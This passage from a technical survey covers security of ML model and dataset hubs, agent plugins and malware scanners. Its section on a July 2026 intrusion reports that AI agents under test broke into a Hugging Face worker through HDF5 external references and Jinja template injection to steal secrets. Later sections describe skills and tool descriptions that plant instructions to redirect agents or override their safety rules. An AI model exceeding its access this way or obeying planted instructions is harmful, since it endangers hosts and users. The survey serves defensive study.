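The library's developers tightened the rules for users in stages. From version 2.20, in 2024, a script ran only if the user set `trust_remote_code=True`. Version 4.0.0, released in July 2025, removed both support for scripts and the setting.

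Removing script support broke datasets that nobody had converted. NelsonGc, in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, reported that GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, no longer loaded, and one of its maintainers replied that they did not have time to fix it. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user with a similar error was advised either to load a copy of the data without a script or to downgrade the library to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Both work, but downgrading also lets the library run scripts from other datasets again. On balance the removal was worthwhile, because a publisher has to convert a dataset only once, while every user of a script had to decide whether to trust it.

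A dataset without a script can still cause harm through its settings and file names. NVD's *CVE-2026-66007 Detail* describes a flaw in how the library, up to version 5.0.0, loaded datasets stored as folders of files. The metadata in such a dataset names each file, and the library did not check that the named file was inside the folder. A stranger's dataset could therefore point to a private file on the user's computer. If the user later saved the dataset or published a new copy, that copy included the private file's contents.

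A related flaw mattered mostly on shared machines. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026), the library unpacked archives to predictable locations and followed any symbolic link it found there. Someone with access to the same machine could plant a link and redirect the unpacked files. Both flaws became known in July 2026, the same month an intruder used a dataset to take control of one of Hugging Face's own workers.

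### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed that the intruders were AI models it was testing. They got in through the service that processes datasets, but Hugging Face described the entry point differently in its two accounts.

| | First account, 16 July | Later account, 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| First path | A dataset loader that ran remote code | An HDF5 file whose external storage pointed to the worker's own disk |
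| Effect | Code execution | Disclosure of the worker's secrets, tokens and source code |
| Second path | Template injection in a dataset's configuration | Jinja template injection through the same loader |
| Effect | Code execution | Code execution |

The first column comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the second from its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary of *Anatomy*. The later account is the better guide because it rests on a reconstruction of some 17,600 actions, whereas Hugging Face wrote the first within days, while it was still assessing the damage.

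In the later account, the first path involved no outside code. The worker parsed a valid data file and followed a reference in it, so a rule against executing outside code would not have prevented the leak. The earlier account's "remote-code dataset loader" sounds like a dataset script, which would mean that Hugging Face was still running such scripts a year after dropping them from its library.

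A rule against fetching remote addresses did not prevent the attack either. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, reports that the agents first tried to make the loader contact the cloud metadata service. The loader blocked the request because the address was not on its list of permitted addresses. The list covered only web addresses, so it did not apply when the agents switched to files on the worker's disk and then to the template.

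Responsibility for the HDF5 part is debatable. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, says in *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* that "this was not an HDF5 vulnerability", because external storage is a documented feature. The group calls the incident a confused-deputy problem, in which someone without access to a file gets a program that has access to read it for them. Its executive director, Heber (2026), concedes that "working as designed" does not resolve the issue and supports a mode for untrusted files that denies outside references by default.

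Such a mode would be more reliable than warnings in the documentation. Many programmers who open HDF5 files have probably never heard of external storage, so they won't think to block it. But scientists use the feature for large collections of data, and the HDF Group is still asking them which restrictions they could accept.

Hugging Face made several changes after the intrusion:

- It closed both paths through the loader. For HDF5, Heber explains, it changed how its own software handles external references, without an update to the HDF5 library.
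- It rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.
- It set stricter rules for which containers its clusters will start.
- It blocked containers in the cluster from reaching the metadata service, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.
- It limited an internal service's credentials to one cluster each, as Callahan (2026), in *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem*, reports.
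- It improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Only the first of these changes repairs the entry point. Most of the others limit what an intruder can do with a worker after exploiting another flaw. Wiz had collected credentials from the metadata service in 2024, yet noze writes that Hugging Face blocked access to it across the whole cluster only after the 2026 intrusion. Hugging Face may have fixed the inference service in 2024 without applying the same restriction to dataset processing.

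### A worker with nothing to steal

Hubs will keep finding flaws in the programs that open uploaded files, so it is safer to design each worker assuming an attacker will control it. An attacker who controls a worker can use anything it can read, reach over the network, or leave behind for later jobs. A worker should therefore hold no credentials, have no network access, and be destroyed after each job.

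Removing the credentials is the most important of these measures. In the HDF5 attack, the worker returned the stolen secrets through the preview service's normal output, so cutting off its network connection would not have stopped the leak. Other sensitive files on its disk could leak the same way, which is why Heber recommends giving programs that read untrusted files as little access to the file system as possible.

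Callahan argues that "network controls will not save you" when the flaw is in local processing. This is right about the HDF5 file but too sweeping for the template injection, since an attacker who can run code but cannot contact other machines has far fewer options. The network block has to be outside the worker, because attacker code running in the loader's process can bypass any list of permitted addresses kept there.

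Discarding the worker after each job protects other customers. In its copy of the converter, HiddenLayer showed that one malicious job could persist and affect other people's models. A fresh container for every job would have prevented that persistence.

A worker without a network connection or credentials cannot download its input or publish its result, so separate programs have to do both, as in the safer arrangement for converting pickles. The program that downloads the files should pass them on without opening them. The result should be in a simple format, such as safetensors or a plain table, because it may still contain content the attacker chose. If a dataset is too large to download in full, the hub could let the worker request parts of it through a local relay that gives access only to that repository.

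Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, recommends that anyone who processes outside data apply the same controls they would to a build runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests software. The comparison is useful because companies already expect a build runner to execute code. But many build runners hold the keys for publishing software, so copying a typical setup would leave out the most important control, which is keeping those keys off the machine.

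Previews and conversions suit these rules best because they are short jobs with a definite result. Hosted inference is harder because loading a large model can take minutes, so starting a new worker for every request would make the service too slow and expensive. A hub can instead keep a worker running for one customer's model, then discard that worker before loading anyone else's.

Demos need the most freedom because many call other services over the internet, and some need an access token from their author to do so. The hub cannot remove that token without breaking the demo, but it can keep its own credentials and those of other customers off the machine that runs it.

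## Plugins and agent skills

Applications that run models also accept add-ons from outside the model's repository. A plugin here means an add-on that the application installs and runs with the application's privileges. Examples include the compiled kernels that transformers can fetch, custom nodes for image generators, tool servers that connect models to outside services, and skills, which are written instructions for AI agents, often with scripts.

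Custom nodes and tool servers are ordinary programs, so they belong to the classes "import" and "run". Skills are harder to classify because an agent may act on a skill's text itself. In early 2026, attackers used skills to spread malware on a large scale.

### How each kind loads

ComfyUI is an image-generation program in which users connect processing steps, called nodes, into a workflow. A custom node is a folder of Python code that adds new steps.

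The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools such as a calendar or a database. An MCP server offers functions and describes each one in plain language. The application passes the descriptions to the model, which can then request a call.

A skill is a folder whose main file is `SKILL.md`. According to *SkillScreen* (2026), this file starts with the skill's name and a description of when to use it, followed by the instructions. The agent can load scripts and reference documents from the folder as it works.

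| | At install | At start | At use | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComfyUI node | An installer downloads the code and the Python packages it needs, and may run an install script | ComfyUI imports the node's Python, even if no workflow uses it | The node's functions run when a workflow reaches them | Often only the user, since nodes can come straight from GitHub |
| Local MCP server | A package installer may run build or install scripts | The application starts the server as a process | The server runs the function that the model requests | At most the package registry, usually after listing |
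| Agent skill | Usually nothing runs; the installer copies files | The agent reads the name and description | The agent reads the instructions and may run commands or scripts | Some registries only index GitHub; ClawHub scans what people upload |

Some MCP servers are remote, but many are packages that run on the user's own computer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills, which run on the user's machine, with MCP, whose code it describes as running on separately administered servers. That description fits only the remote servers. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which local servers enabled serious attacks with the privileges of the application that used them.

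Koc and colleagues also describe attacks through tool descriptions. In tool poisoning, a description contains instructions that the model may follow. In a "rug pull", the tools change after the user has approved them. A remote server can do both, so keeping its code off the user's machine gives only partial protection.

### Why skills are hard to classify

A text editor only parses `SKILL.md`, while an agent with a command line may carry out its instructions. The label "followed as an instruction" covers this, but nobody can compute a skill's full class in advance, because the agent chooses its commands partly from the user's request and may choose differently next time. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, add that the same text can do different things on different hosts, depending on the tools each host gives its agent.

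Checking for scripts is not enough, because 84.2% of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues labelled in malicious skills were in `SKILL.md` files and only 8.5% were in executable code. Most skills also have no scripts. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and found scripts in 44% of those from ClawHub and 12–16% of those from other sources.

Sometimes neither a skill's instructions nor its script looks harmful alone. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a presentation-editing skill from a research repository. Its instructions tell the agent to package the finished file and then always run a backup script, which uploads whatever file it receives to a fixed web address. Backups are a normal part of such instructions, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to read the instructions and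 the script together to see that the skill sends every edited presentation to a stranger.

### Attacks through ComfyUI nodes

CyberMaterial's *ComfyUI Security Breach Unveiled* (June 2024) reported that a custom node called ComfyUI_LLMVISION could steal browser passwords and credit card details. The node's author had hidden the malicious code in custom install files, so someone who read only the node's main code would probably have missed it.

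Custom nodes for ComfyUI can be dangerous even when they aren't malicious. *Don't Get Too Comfortable* (Onitza-Klugman, McNamara and Ward, 2024) showed that seemingly minor flaws in these nodes could let an attacker take over the whole server. ComfyUI had more than 1,300 node extensions at the time.

Attackers have also used nodes that a server's owner never chose to install. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes an attacker who scanned the internet for exposed ComfyUI servers, used custom nodes to run code on them, and installed cryptocurrency miners. According to heise's *ComfyUI servers*, a fake "GPU Performance Monitor" node then downloaded the malware again every six hours.

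### The first audits of ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is its public skill registry. An attacker initially needed only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old to publish there, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported 341 as malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills had professional-looking documentation with a false list of prerequisites. The instructions for Windows users were to download and run a program from a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open. Mac users were instructed to paste into their terminal a script that installed a commercial password stealer. The skill folder didn't need to contain any malware, because users who followed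 the instructions got it from elsewhere.

Of the other six skills, three prompted users to install a fake authentication tool, two hid a backdoor in otherwise working code, and one was disguised as a weather tool and stole the agent's stored credentials.

Koi doesn't formally define "malicious", but one of its researchers checked every finding, and the published examples are plainly malware. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The count of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the registry had fallen from 11.9% to under 8%.

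Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) audited 3,984 skills in a technical report for the security company Snyk, published on 5 February. The skills came from ClawHub and the 100 most used on another registry, skills.sh. Their tool, which combined fixed rules with language models that judged the text, flagged 534 skills (13.4%) for at least one critical issue, meaning signs of prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. The researchers then confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious.

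The 534 are alerts, and the 76 are a minimum because the researchers did not have time to review every flagged skill. They counted copies under different names separately, so the 76 include fewer distinct attacks. Both companies scanned all of ClawHub, so Snyk probably confirmed fewer malicious skills than Koi because it left some flagged skills unreviewed. The report also lists less severe issues in 36.8% of skills, a figure that *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, misreports as the share of malicious ones. Many of those issues are risky practices in non-malicious skills, such as reading outside web pages.

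Even the number of confirmed cases depends on the definition used. Snyk's 76 include two skills that, by its own account, took no malicious action as such but tried to persuade the agent to abandon its safety rules. A researcher who counted only malware would exclude them.

### Later measurements

Liu and colleagues' study, which appeared at USENIX Security in August 2026, uses a stricter definition: a malicious skill had to show at least one of six harmful behaviours, such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and its implementation had to indicate intentional abuse. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two registries that index GitHub and searched them for suspicious patterns. They ran the 4,287 candidates in isolated containers baited with fake credentials. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious. The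 registries removed all 157.

| Study | Skills examined | How the researchers confirmed malice | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, around the start of February | Manual validation | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub, early February | Manual review of some flagged skills | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two other registries, January | Test runs, then review by two people | 157 (0.16%) |
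| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub, April | Test runs and manual review | 627 (0.95%) |

The figure of 0.16% is probably too low. Each container ran for at most 60 seconds, so the test would have missed attacks that need more time or several sessions. When Liu and colleagues re-examined a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, they judged 1.9% to be missed attacks, which would mean roughly 80 more overall. They found dormant triggers in most of the others, so the true number could be even higher.

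The differences between the studies also reflect a few prolific attackers. One actor published more than half of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues identified, and two publishers accounted for 88% of those that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. A single account can therefore sharply change a registry's percentage of malicious skills without much changing the danger to someone who installs a popular skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found similarly little variety among 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86.3% of which used a fake prerequisite.

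### What ClawHub changed

On 7 February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, would scan every skill published on ClawHub. A language model would also analyse each skill's text and files. ClawHub would approve skills with a benign verdict, label suspicious ones, block downloads of malicious ones, and rescan all active skills daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that harmful instructions in plain language would not match a virus signature.

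ClawHub has since broadened its checks. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists scanners from Nvidia and Tencent alongside ClawHub's own risk analysis, which checks whether a skill's stated purpose, requested access and contents are consistent with each other. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because Tencent's scanner can't yet inspect them. Under its current rules, moderators can hide listings, and accounts that keep showing signs of abuse can lose access automatically after a warning.

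Removals seem to have worked, though slowly. Of the 627 malicious skills in Zhao and colleagues' April snapshot, only 23 were still identifiable in the registry by 15 July, all of which ClawHub had labelled malicious or suspicious. But 20 of the 627 came from an account Snyk had already publicly named in February.

### Permission manifests

A permission manifest lists what a plugin needs, such as particular folders, websites or credentials. Reviewers can compare it with the plugin's contents. If the host also enforces the manifest, a backup script without network permission cannot upload a presentation.

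Few skill publishers declare permissions. Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub's skills for 12 kinds of sensitive capability, such as shell commands and network access. Only 450 of their 153,986 matches came from declared fields, and the rest came from patterns in the text. Their detector checked the declared fields first, so the text search did not lower that count, but the detector may have missed fields with unfamiliar names. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* advises publishers to declare permissions, but a declaration restricts a skill only if the host enforces it.

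Even an enforced manifest may protect too little if it covers only the scripts, because a skill's text can persuade an agent to do the same things itself. The publisher of the presentation skill could delete the backup script and tell the agent to upload the file using its own network access, which it may need for other work. In ClawHavoc, the text could also persuade a person to run the installer, outside the agent's control.

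A benign skill with an accurate manifest can lead to the same result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetch outside content, such as web pages or forum posts, where an attacker can plant instructions. The manifest can also be part of the attack, since the agent reads it. *MalSkillBench* describes two skills whose manifests redefine the agent's identity and goals.

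A host can answer part of this objection by applying the manifest to everything the agent does while it uses the skill. That would stop the presentation upload however the publisher arranged it. But many tasks involve several skills, and a skill that is allowed to read private files becomes dangerous when used with one that is allowed to send email. A skill's instructions also remain in the agent's context after the agent finishes using it, so the host would have to decide when the restrictions end.

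### Signing and review before listing

A signature lets a host check that a skill is the version its publisher released. This would help protect skills in registries that link to GitHub instead of storing copies. In two such registries, Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in seven repositories whose abandoned account names an attacker could have registered. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads. Storing a fixed copy of each skill, as ClawHub does, also prevents this attack.

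Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, described signing on ClawHub as proposed but not yet implemented in mid-2026. Signing would not have stopped ClawHavoc, whose publishers could have signed their own malware. A signature also does not cover instructions that a skill downloads later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that regularly checks for new versions of its own instructions and installs them. Whoever controls the website can change what the agent does without publishing a new version on ClawHub.

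Reviewing skills before listing them can catch malware that signing would let through, but the volume makes careful human review difficult. ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in 91 days, according to Xiong and Zhang, and 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. Automated review also misses some skills. In a small human-checked sample, the best of ClawHub's three scanners at the time flagged about 61% of the skills that needed a closer look.

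### Isolation

The three kinds of plugin need isolation in different places. ComfyUI can run in a container without access to the user's browser profile, which would have stopped ComfyUI_LLMVISION from reading the saved passwords. The ComfyUI server also needs protection from the internet, since the attackers in the Censys case looked for exposed servers. A local MCP server is already a separate process, so the operating system can restrict its file and network access without restricting the rest of the application.

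A host can isolate a skill's scripts in the same way, but the skill's instructions must enter the agent's context to be useful. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that nothing separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to. The host must therefore isolate the whole agent, for example by giving it only the files for the current task and credentials that expire soon afterwards.

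This suits programming tasks, where the agent can work on a copy of the code and a person can inspect the result. It works less well for a personal assistant like OpenClaw, which people connect to their email and calendars so that it can act for them. The host can require the user's approval before such an agent sends a message, makes a payment or installs anything. Frequent requests would make the assistant less useful and encourage people to approve without reading, so the host should ask only before actions that are hard to undo.

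## How scanners decide and how often they are wrong

Nobody can read millions of repositories by hand, so hubs and companies use scanners, which inspect an artifact and report whether it looks dangerous. The user then decides whether to load the file, because a scanner, unlike PickleBall and other restricted loaders, doesn't stop anything from running. A missed attack gives users false confidence, and frequent false alarms lead them to ignore warnings.

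### Comparing imports with a list

Most scanners for pickle files are static, which means that they read a file without loading it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes picklescan and ModelScan, two open-source tools, as checks for dangerous imports. Such a check has four steps:

1. Find the pickle, which may be inside a ZIP archive or another wrapper.
2. Translate its bytes into a list of opcodes without executing them.
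3. Record the module and name of every object that the opcodes import.
4. Compare these names with a list. With a denylist, the scanner flags any name on the list. With an allowlist, it flags any name that is missing from the list.

| Scanner | What it reads | What triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program | Every file | A match with known malware |
| picklescan | Pickles | Imports on a denylist, or unfamiliar ones |
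| ModelScan, from Protect AI | Pickles and related formats, Keras, TensorFlow | Functions, layers or operators on a denylist |
| Fickling, from Trail of Bits | Pickles | Imports outside a short allowlist |
| Guardian, from Protect AI | Pickle, Keras and other model formats | Known kinds of exploit |
| JFrog's scanner | Model files that contain code | Code that appears malicious on closer analysis |

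According to Hugging Face, ClamAV catches many dangerous files but not pickle exploits, so the company added a scan of pickle imports. It later began contributing to picklescan because it had built much the same tool internally. Guardian also draws on reports from people Protect AI pays to find flaws, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page.

A list of names can't distinguish between good and bad uses of the same function. For example, Qin and colleagues found that picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling all flag the YOLO11 model's pickle, which imports `getattr` only to fetch a method of one of the model's own layers. Fickling's default allowlist contains little more than a few built-in types such as `set` and `bool`. Even plain weights need other imports, so Fickling flags almost every PyTorch model.

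### Following values to a dangerous call

Data-flow analysis examines what a file does with its imports by tracking where each value comes from and which calls receive it. For YOLO11, it would find that `getattr` receives a layer and the word `forward`, which makes the call harmless.

In taint analysis, a common form of this method, the scanner's developers define sources, where sensitive values enter a program, and sinks, where those values could do damage. A source might be the environment variables, which often contain access tokens, and a sink a function that sends a web request. The scanner raises an alert if a value can travel from a source to a sink. A script that reads an environment variable and separately downloads weights would not trigger an alert.

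JFrog's scanner converts code inside a model back into readable form and then analyses its data flow. JFrog (2025) claims that this eliminates more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce on Hugging Face. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded Keras models with harmless Lambda layers, the scanner still marked them "Unsafe" and reported malicious code in them.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, simulates the pickle machine but records imports and calls instead of performing them. It then removes routine steps, which shortens the average record from about 255,000 tokens to 28,000. A language model judges whether the remaining behaviour is consistent with normal model loading. On a test set of 959 benign and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught every malicious model and flagged 0.7% of the benign ones.

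These results depend on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, all of them obvious demonstrations of an attack that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes. The default model, from DeepSeek, sometimes concluded that a file was harmless but then labeled it malicious, which accounted for seven of its 20 false alarms over three runs. An attacker could also put text in a pickle to mislead the language model. One attempt by the researchers failed, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated one might work.

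### Loading the file and recording what happens

A dynamic scanner loads the model, preferably on an isolated machine, and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact another computer. ModelTracer, built by Casey and colleagues, also records Python function calls. It then searches the record for signs that the model opened a network connection, started another program or changed a file's permissions, and a person reviews the matches.

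Ordinary machine-learning libraries do some of these things too. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) report that 84% of the models flagged by Casey and colleagues' method were false positives. Their scanner, ModelShield, links each system call to the loading or inference step that caused it, then looks for harmful sequences. For instance, reading a private key triggers an alert only if the program then sends a similar amount of data over the network.

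ModelShield also runs each model on a made-up input, because some payloads run only when someone uses the model. Of 41 malicious models it found on Hugging Face, 19 ran their payloads only then, so a scanner that stopped after loading the model would have missed them.

A dynamic scanner misses any payload that needs a package, operating system or input the scanner doesn't provide. It also has to execute the attacker's code, so it needs the same isolation as a hub's other workers.

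### MalHug's three months at Ant Group

MalHug, which Zhao and colleagues built for *Models Are Codes*, combines several static methods:

1. For a dataset, it extracts the loading script and searches it for risky libraries and functions.
2. For a model, it extracts any suspicious code without running it. It disassembles pickles, uses Fickling to convert suspicious ones into a readable form, and takes out code that they pass to functions. It also recovers the Python functions stored in Keras Lambda layers. For TensorFlow models, it only notes operators that read or write files.
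3. It applies taint analysis to the extracted code, with different sources and sinks for different threats, such as stealing data or giving an attacker remote control.
4. It searches for patterns that taint analysis can miss, such as shell commands stored as text.

The Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group ran MalHug for more than three months in 2024 on its own mirror of Hugging Face. The system examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, 179.4 terabytes in all. It found 91 malicious models, some of which were researchers' demonstrations, and nine malicious dataset scripts.

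Zhao and colleagues do not report MalHug's precision, the share of its alerts that were correct. Experienced researchers reviewed the findings by hand, but the paper does not report how many they rejected. It also does not measure how many malicious files MalHug missed, because no good collection of labelled examples existed at the time. It compares MalHug with other scanners only by their features.

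The counts from the initial search for risky functions give some idea of how much work the later steps did.

| Where the match occurred | `getattr` | Other risky functions or features | Malicious artifacts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle-based models | 3,775 | 78 | 76 |
| Keras Lambda layers | – | 72 | 15 |
| TensorFlow operators | – | 35 | 0 |
| Dataset scripts | 456 | 223 | 9 |

None of the 4,231 uses of `getattr` was malicious. Without them, the search found 78 matches in pickles, close to the 76 malicious pickle-based models. A plain denylist that left out `getattr` might have done nearly as well on pickles as the whole pipeline. This comparison is rough because one file can produce several matches and the published counts cover only the main functions. For Keras models and dataset scripts, the later analysis clearly removed many more false positives.

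### Tests on models with known labels

For their PickleBall paper, Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan and ModelTracer on their collection of 84 malicious and 252 benign models. Ali and Case later ran ModelScan and five other tools on the same collection and got the same results for ModelScan.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Benign models flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static, denylist | 9 | 16 |
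| ModelTracer | Dynamic | 40 | 0 |
| picklescan | Static, both kinds of list | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Static | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Static, allowlist | 82 | 252 |
| DynaHug | Dynamic, trained on benign models | 0 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | 37 | 0 |

All 16 of ModelScan's false alarms involved `getattr`. Of the nine malicious models it missed, five called functions that were not on its denylist. Most of the others loaded more content while running, which a static scanner doesn't detect. ModelTracer missed 40 models, largely because it ignores file reads and writes. DynaHug learned normal behavior from text-generation models, so it classified everything in the collection as abnormal.

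Whether 23 of ModelShield's 37 misses count as errors depends on the definition of harmful. These files ran without doing anything harmful under ModelShield's definition, and 16 of them only printed a message. A hub that wants to remove active malware could reasonably ignore them. But they matter to a user who wants to know whether a file runs a stranger's code, because its author could have made it do something worse.

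Fickling's result is probably not a fair measure of the tool. Ali and Case report that it couldn't parse PyTorch archives and crashed on some opcodes. In Qin and colleagues' larger test, which used many of the same models, Fickling analysed 98.9% of the files and missed only 1.2% of the malicious ones it could read, but it also flagged 99.5% of the benign ones.

The studies also report different results for picklescan, which flagged 6.3% of benign models in Ali and Case's test and 28.7% in Qin and colleagues'. Qin and colleagues deliberately included files that had caused trouble for scanners, but this explains only part of the gap. Their totals imply that picklescan flagged about 95 of the benign PickleBall models, compared with 16 in Ali and Case's test. Qin and colleagues may have counted warnings about unfamiliar imports as alerts, while Ali and Case counted only imports that picklescan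 considers dangerous. Anyone who quotes a false-positive rate for picklescan should therefore specify which warnings it includes.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious repositories are rare. Suppose a hub has a million repositories, 10 of them malicious, and its scanner flags all 10 but also flags 1% of the benign ones. That 1% is about 10,000 repositories, so only about one alert in 1,000 is correct.

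In general, let *p* be the share of repositories that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious repositories that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of benign repositories that it flags. The share of alerts that are correct is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table shows this share for a scanner that catches everything (*s* = 1).

| Benign repositories flagged | False alerts per million repositories | Correct alerts if 1 in 100,000 is malicious | Correct alerts if 1 in 10,000 is malicious | Correct alerts if 1 in 1,000 is malicious |
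|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 50,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |

Catching more attacks barely improves these figures. A scanner that caught half of the malicious repositories in the original example would also produce about 10,000 false alerts. If JFrog's 96% reduction applied to the original example, about 400 false alerts would remain, and 2.4% of alerts would be correct.

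The table covers a realistic range. MalHug found about one malicious model in 7,800. In spring 2026, ModelShield found 41 among 105,000 newly uploaded models on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and counting only those gives a rate of about one in 50,000.

Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 models from the hub, and 565 were flagged by at least one scanner. Manual inspection confirmed eight of these (1.4%) as malicious. Flagging a model whenever any scanner does catches more attacks but also brings in every scanner's false alarms. Hugging Face's overall label has the same drawback, since Digregorio and colleagues found that it follows the most severe scanner verdict.

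Qin and colleagues found 21 pickle-based files labelled "unsafe" by Hugging Face in popular recent repositories. They inspected all 21 and found no malicious behaviour. Most of the files were versions of YOLO that use `getattr`.

### Why denylists stay incomplete

A denylist contains only functions that someone has already recognised as dangerous. New packages and releases keep adding functions that a pickle can call, and some harmless-looking functions call dangerous ones internally. Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs, quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, calls such lists "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change.

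Lengthening a denylist helps only up to a point, because many functions, such as `getattr`, are useful to both attackers and honest publishers. Adding them increases false alarms as well as detections. An allowlist doesn't require anyone to anticipate new attacks, but someone has to keep adding the functions that legitimate models need.

Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, presented new attacks that evaded ten scanners to varying degrees, and also PyTorch's default loader.

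### When a scanner and a loader read a file differently

Even with a complete list, a scanner can't detect the dangerous part of a file if it never reaches it. Each machine-learning library has its own rules for finding and unpacking a pickle, and a scanner that imitates these rules can get them wrong. In Qin and colleagues' study, picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to scan seven malicious files that the intended libraries could load.

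Scanners and loaders can also handle broken files differently. Zanki explains that picklescan first checked whether a pickle was valid and scanned it only if it was. Python's loader does not check first, so it may run code near the start of a broken file. ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that picklescan had missed. Hugging Face removed them, and its developers changed picklescan to handle broken files better.

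DITTO avoids the unpacking problem by letting the real library find the pickle, then intercepting it before it runs. This works as long as the scanner uses the same library as the eventual user. Using simple formats such as safetensors, as language-theoretic security advises, would also help because there are fewer ways to misread them.

A failed scan should count as a warning. ModelScan's reported miss rate of 8.4% in Qin and colleagues' test excludes malicious files it couldn't analyse. ModelScan wrongly passed seven files and, by implication, failed to read about nine more, so someone who treated "no result" as "safe" would have accepted about 17% of the malicious files. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file on the hub without a badge may be awaiting its malware scan, or the scan may have failed.

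### What the scan leaves out

Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling inspect model files, but other artifacts can also cause code to run. These scanners do not check the instructions a chat template adds to a prompt, and Hugging Face's other scans also passed Fogel and colleagues' poisoned template.

Scanners can also miss attacks that use references in configuration files. A pickle scanner would have found nothing in a repository that exploited CVE-2026-4372 through a setting in `config.json`. Some commercial scanners may examine configuration files, but to recognise this attack they would have to account for how particular versions of transformers interpreted that setting.

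Container artifacts also need their own tools. An antivirus program can search a finished image for known malware, but it can't check what the application downloads later. A clean pickle scan is irrelevant for all of these artifacts.

### The case for scanning anyway

One argument for scanning is its speed. In Qin and colleagues' test, picklescan took about 0.2 seconds per model on a laptop. At that rate, one laptop could scan a million models in less than two and a half days, not counting download time. Scanning also doesn't require users to change their software, and old models continue to load.

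Scanners also catch common malware, because many attackers reuse published code or call the most obvious functions. Picklescan detected 79 of the 84 malicious models in the PickleBall collection, though this may overstate its performance on new uploads because earlier scanners had found nearly all of those models. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, ModelScan detected 12, picklescan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. Even a hub that used only ModelScan could remove 12 of them automatically.

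False alarms are less of a problem if an alert leads to a closer check instead of an immediate ban. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a second stage that checks whether automatically running code is malicious. ModelShield could also serve as a second stage. A single installation can test about 4,900 models a day, so it would need almost seven months for a million repositories but only about two days for the 10,000 alerts in the original example. People would then have to review only the remaining alerts.

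An attack that passes the quick scan never reaches the closer one. A hub can reduce this risk by also testing every file the quick scanner couldn't read and a random sample of unflagged files. At the hub's current rate of growth, a few installations of ModelShield could probably test all new uploads, though not every later change to existing repositories.

For an individual user, an alert is most useful as a reason to look for another version of the model. If the repository also offers a safetensors version, the user can load that without checking whether the pickle warning was correct.

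## Malicious repositories found in practice

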